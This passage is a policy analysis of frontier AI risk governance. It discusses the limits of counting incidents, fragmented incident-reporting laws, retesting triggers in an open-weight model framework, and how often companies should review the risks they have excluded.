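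Counting incidents would be much too slow a way to detect a change in the risk of rare catastrophes. With five attempts a year, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6.3% would increase the expected frequency of successful attacks from one every ten years to about one every three. Officials could wait several years without being able to tell the difference. Reports of failed attempts would show changes sooner.

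Incident reports are also hard to add up or trace to particular models, and they tend to miss harms that unfold slowly. Ziosi and colleagues found that there is no shared definition of a reportable incident and that databases use incompatible fields. They wrote in February 2026 that mandatory reporting was concentrated in the EU. The American state laws extend it, but they set different deadlines and send reports to more than one office. Only a small fraction of reported incidents have led to any visible response, and a rising number of reports could overwhelm regulators. A common form with a field for the model involved would be a modest improvement that California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office could agree on.

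A company can exclude a risk for a good reason that later stops being true. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. This is sensible, but it would miss changes outside the company, such as a rival's release or a new source of dangerous materials, which reviews on fixed dates would catch.

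The same framework recommends its most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and standardised checks for those that only equal them. As the best closed models improve, increasingly dangerous open models can qualify for the lighter, standardised checks. Retesting does not prevent small contributions from adding up if the standard for judging the results moves too.

Reviews must also be frequent enough. Suppose that a company excludes a risk before the first release in the table and then releases a model every two months. The fifth release, which crosses the 1.5-times trigger, comes ten months after the exclusion. A yearly review would catch the problem two months late, after the sixth release. So would a review every six months, because the releases would not yet have crossed the trigger at the first review. A review before every release would catch it in time.

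A promise to review "periodically" is too vague to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider's framework 10% on how it allows for improvements made to a model after its main training. The provider promised periodic reviews and repeat assessments when it reached set thresholds, but gave no safety margin or forecast. A better commitment would set a review date, list each excluded risk and why it was excluded, and state what evidence would reverse the decision. Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028, and an auditor there could ask for that list.
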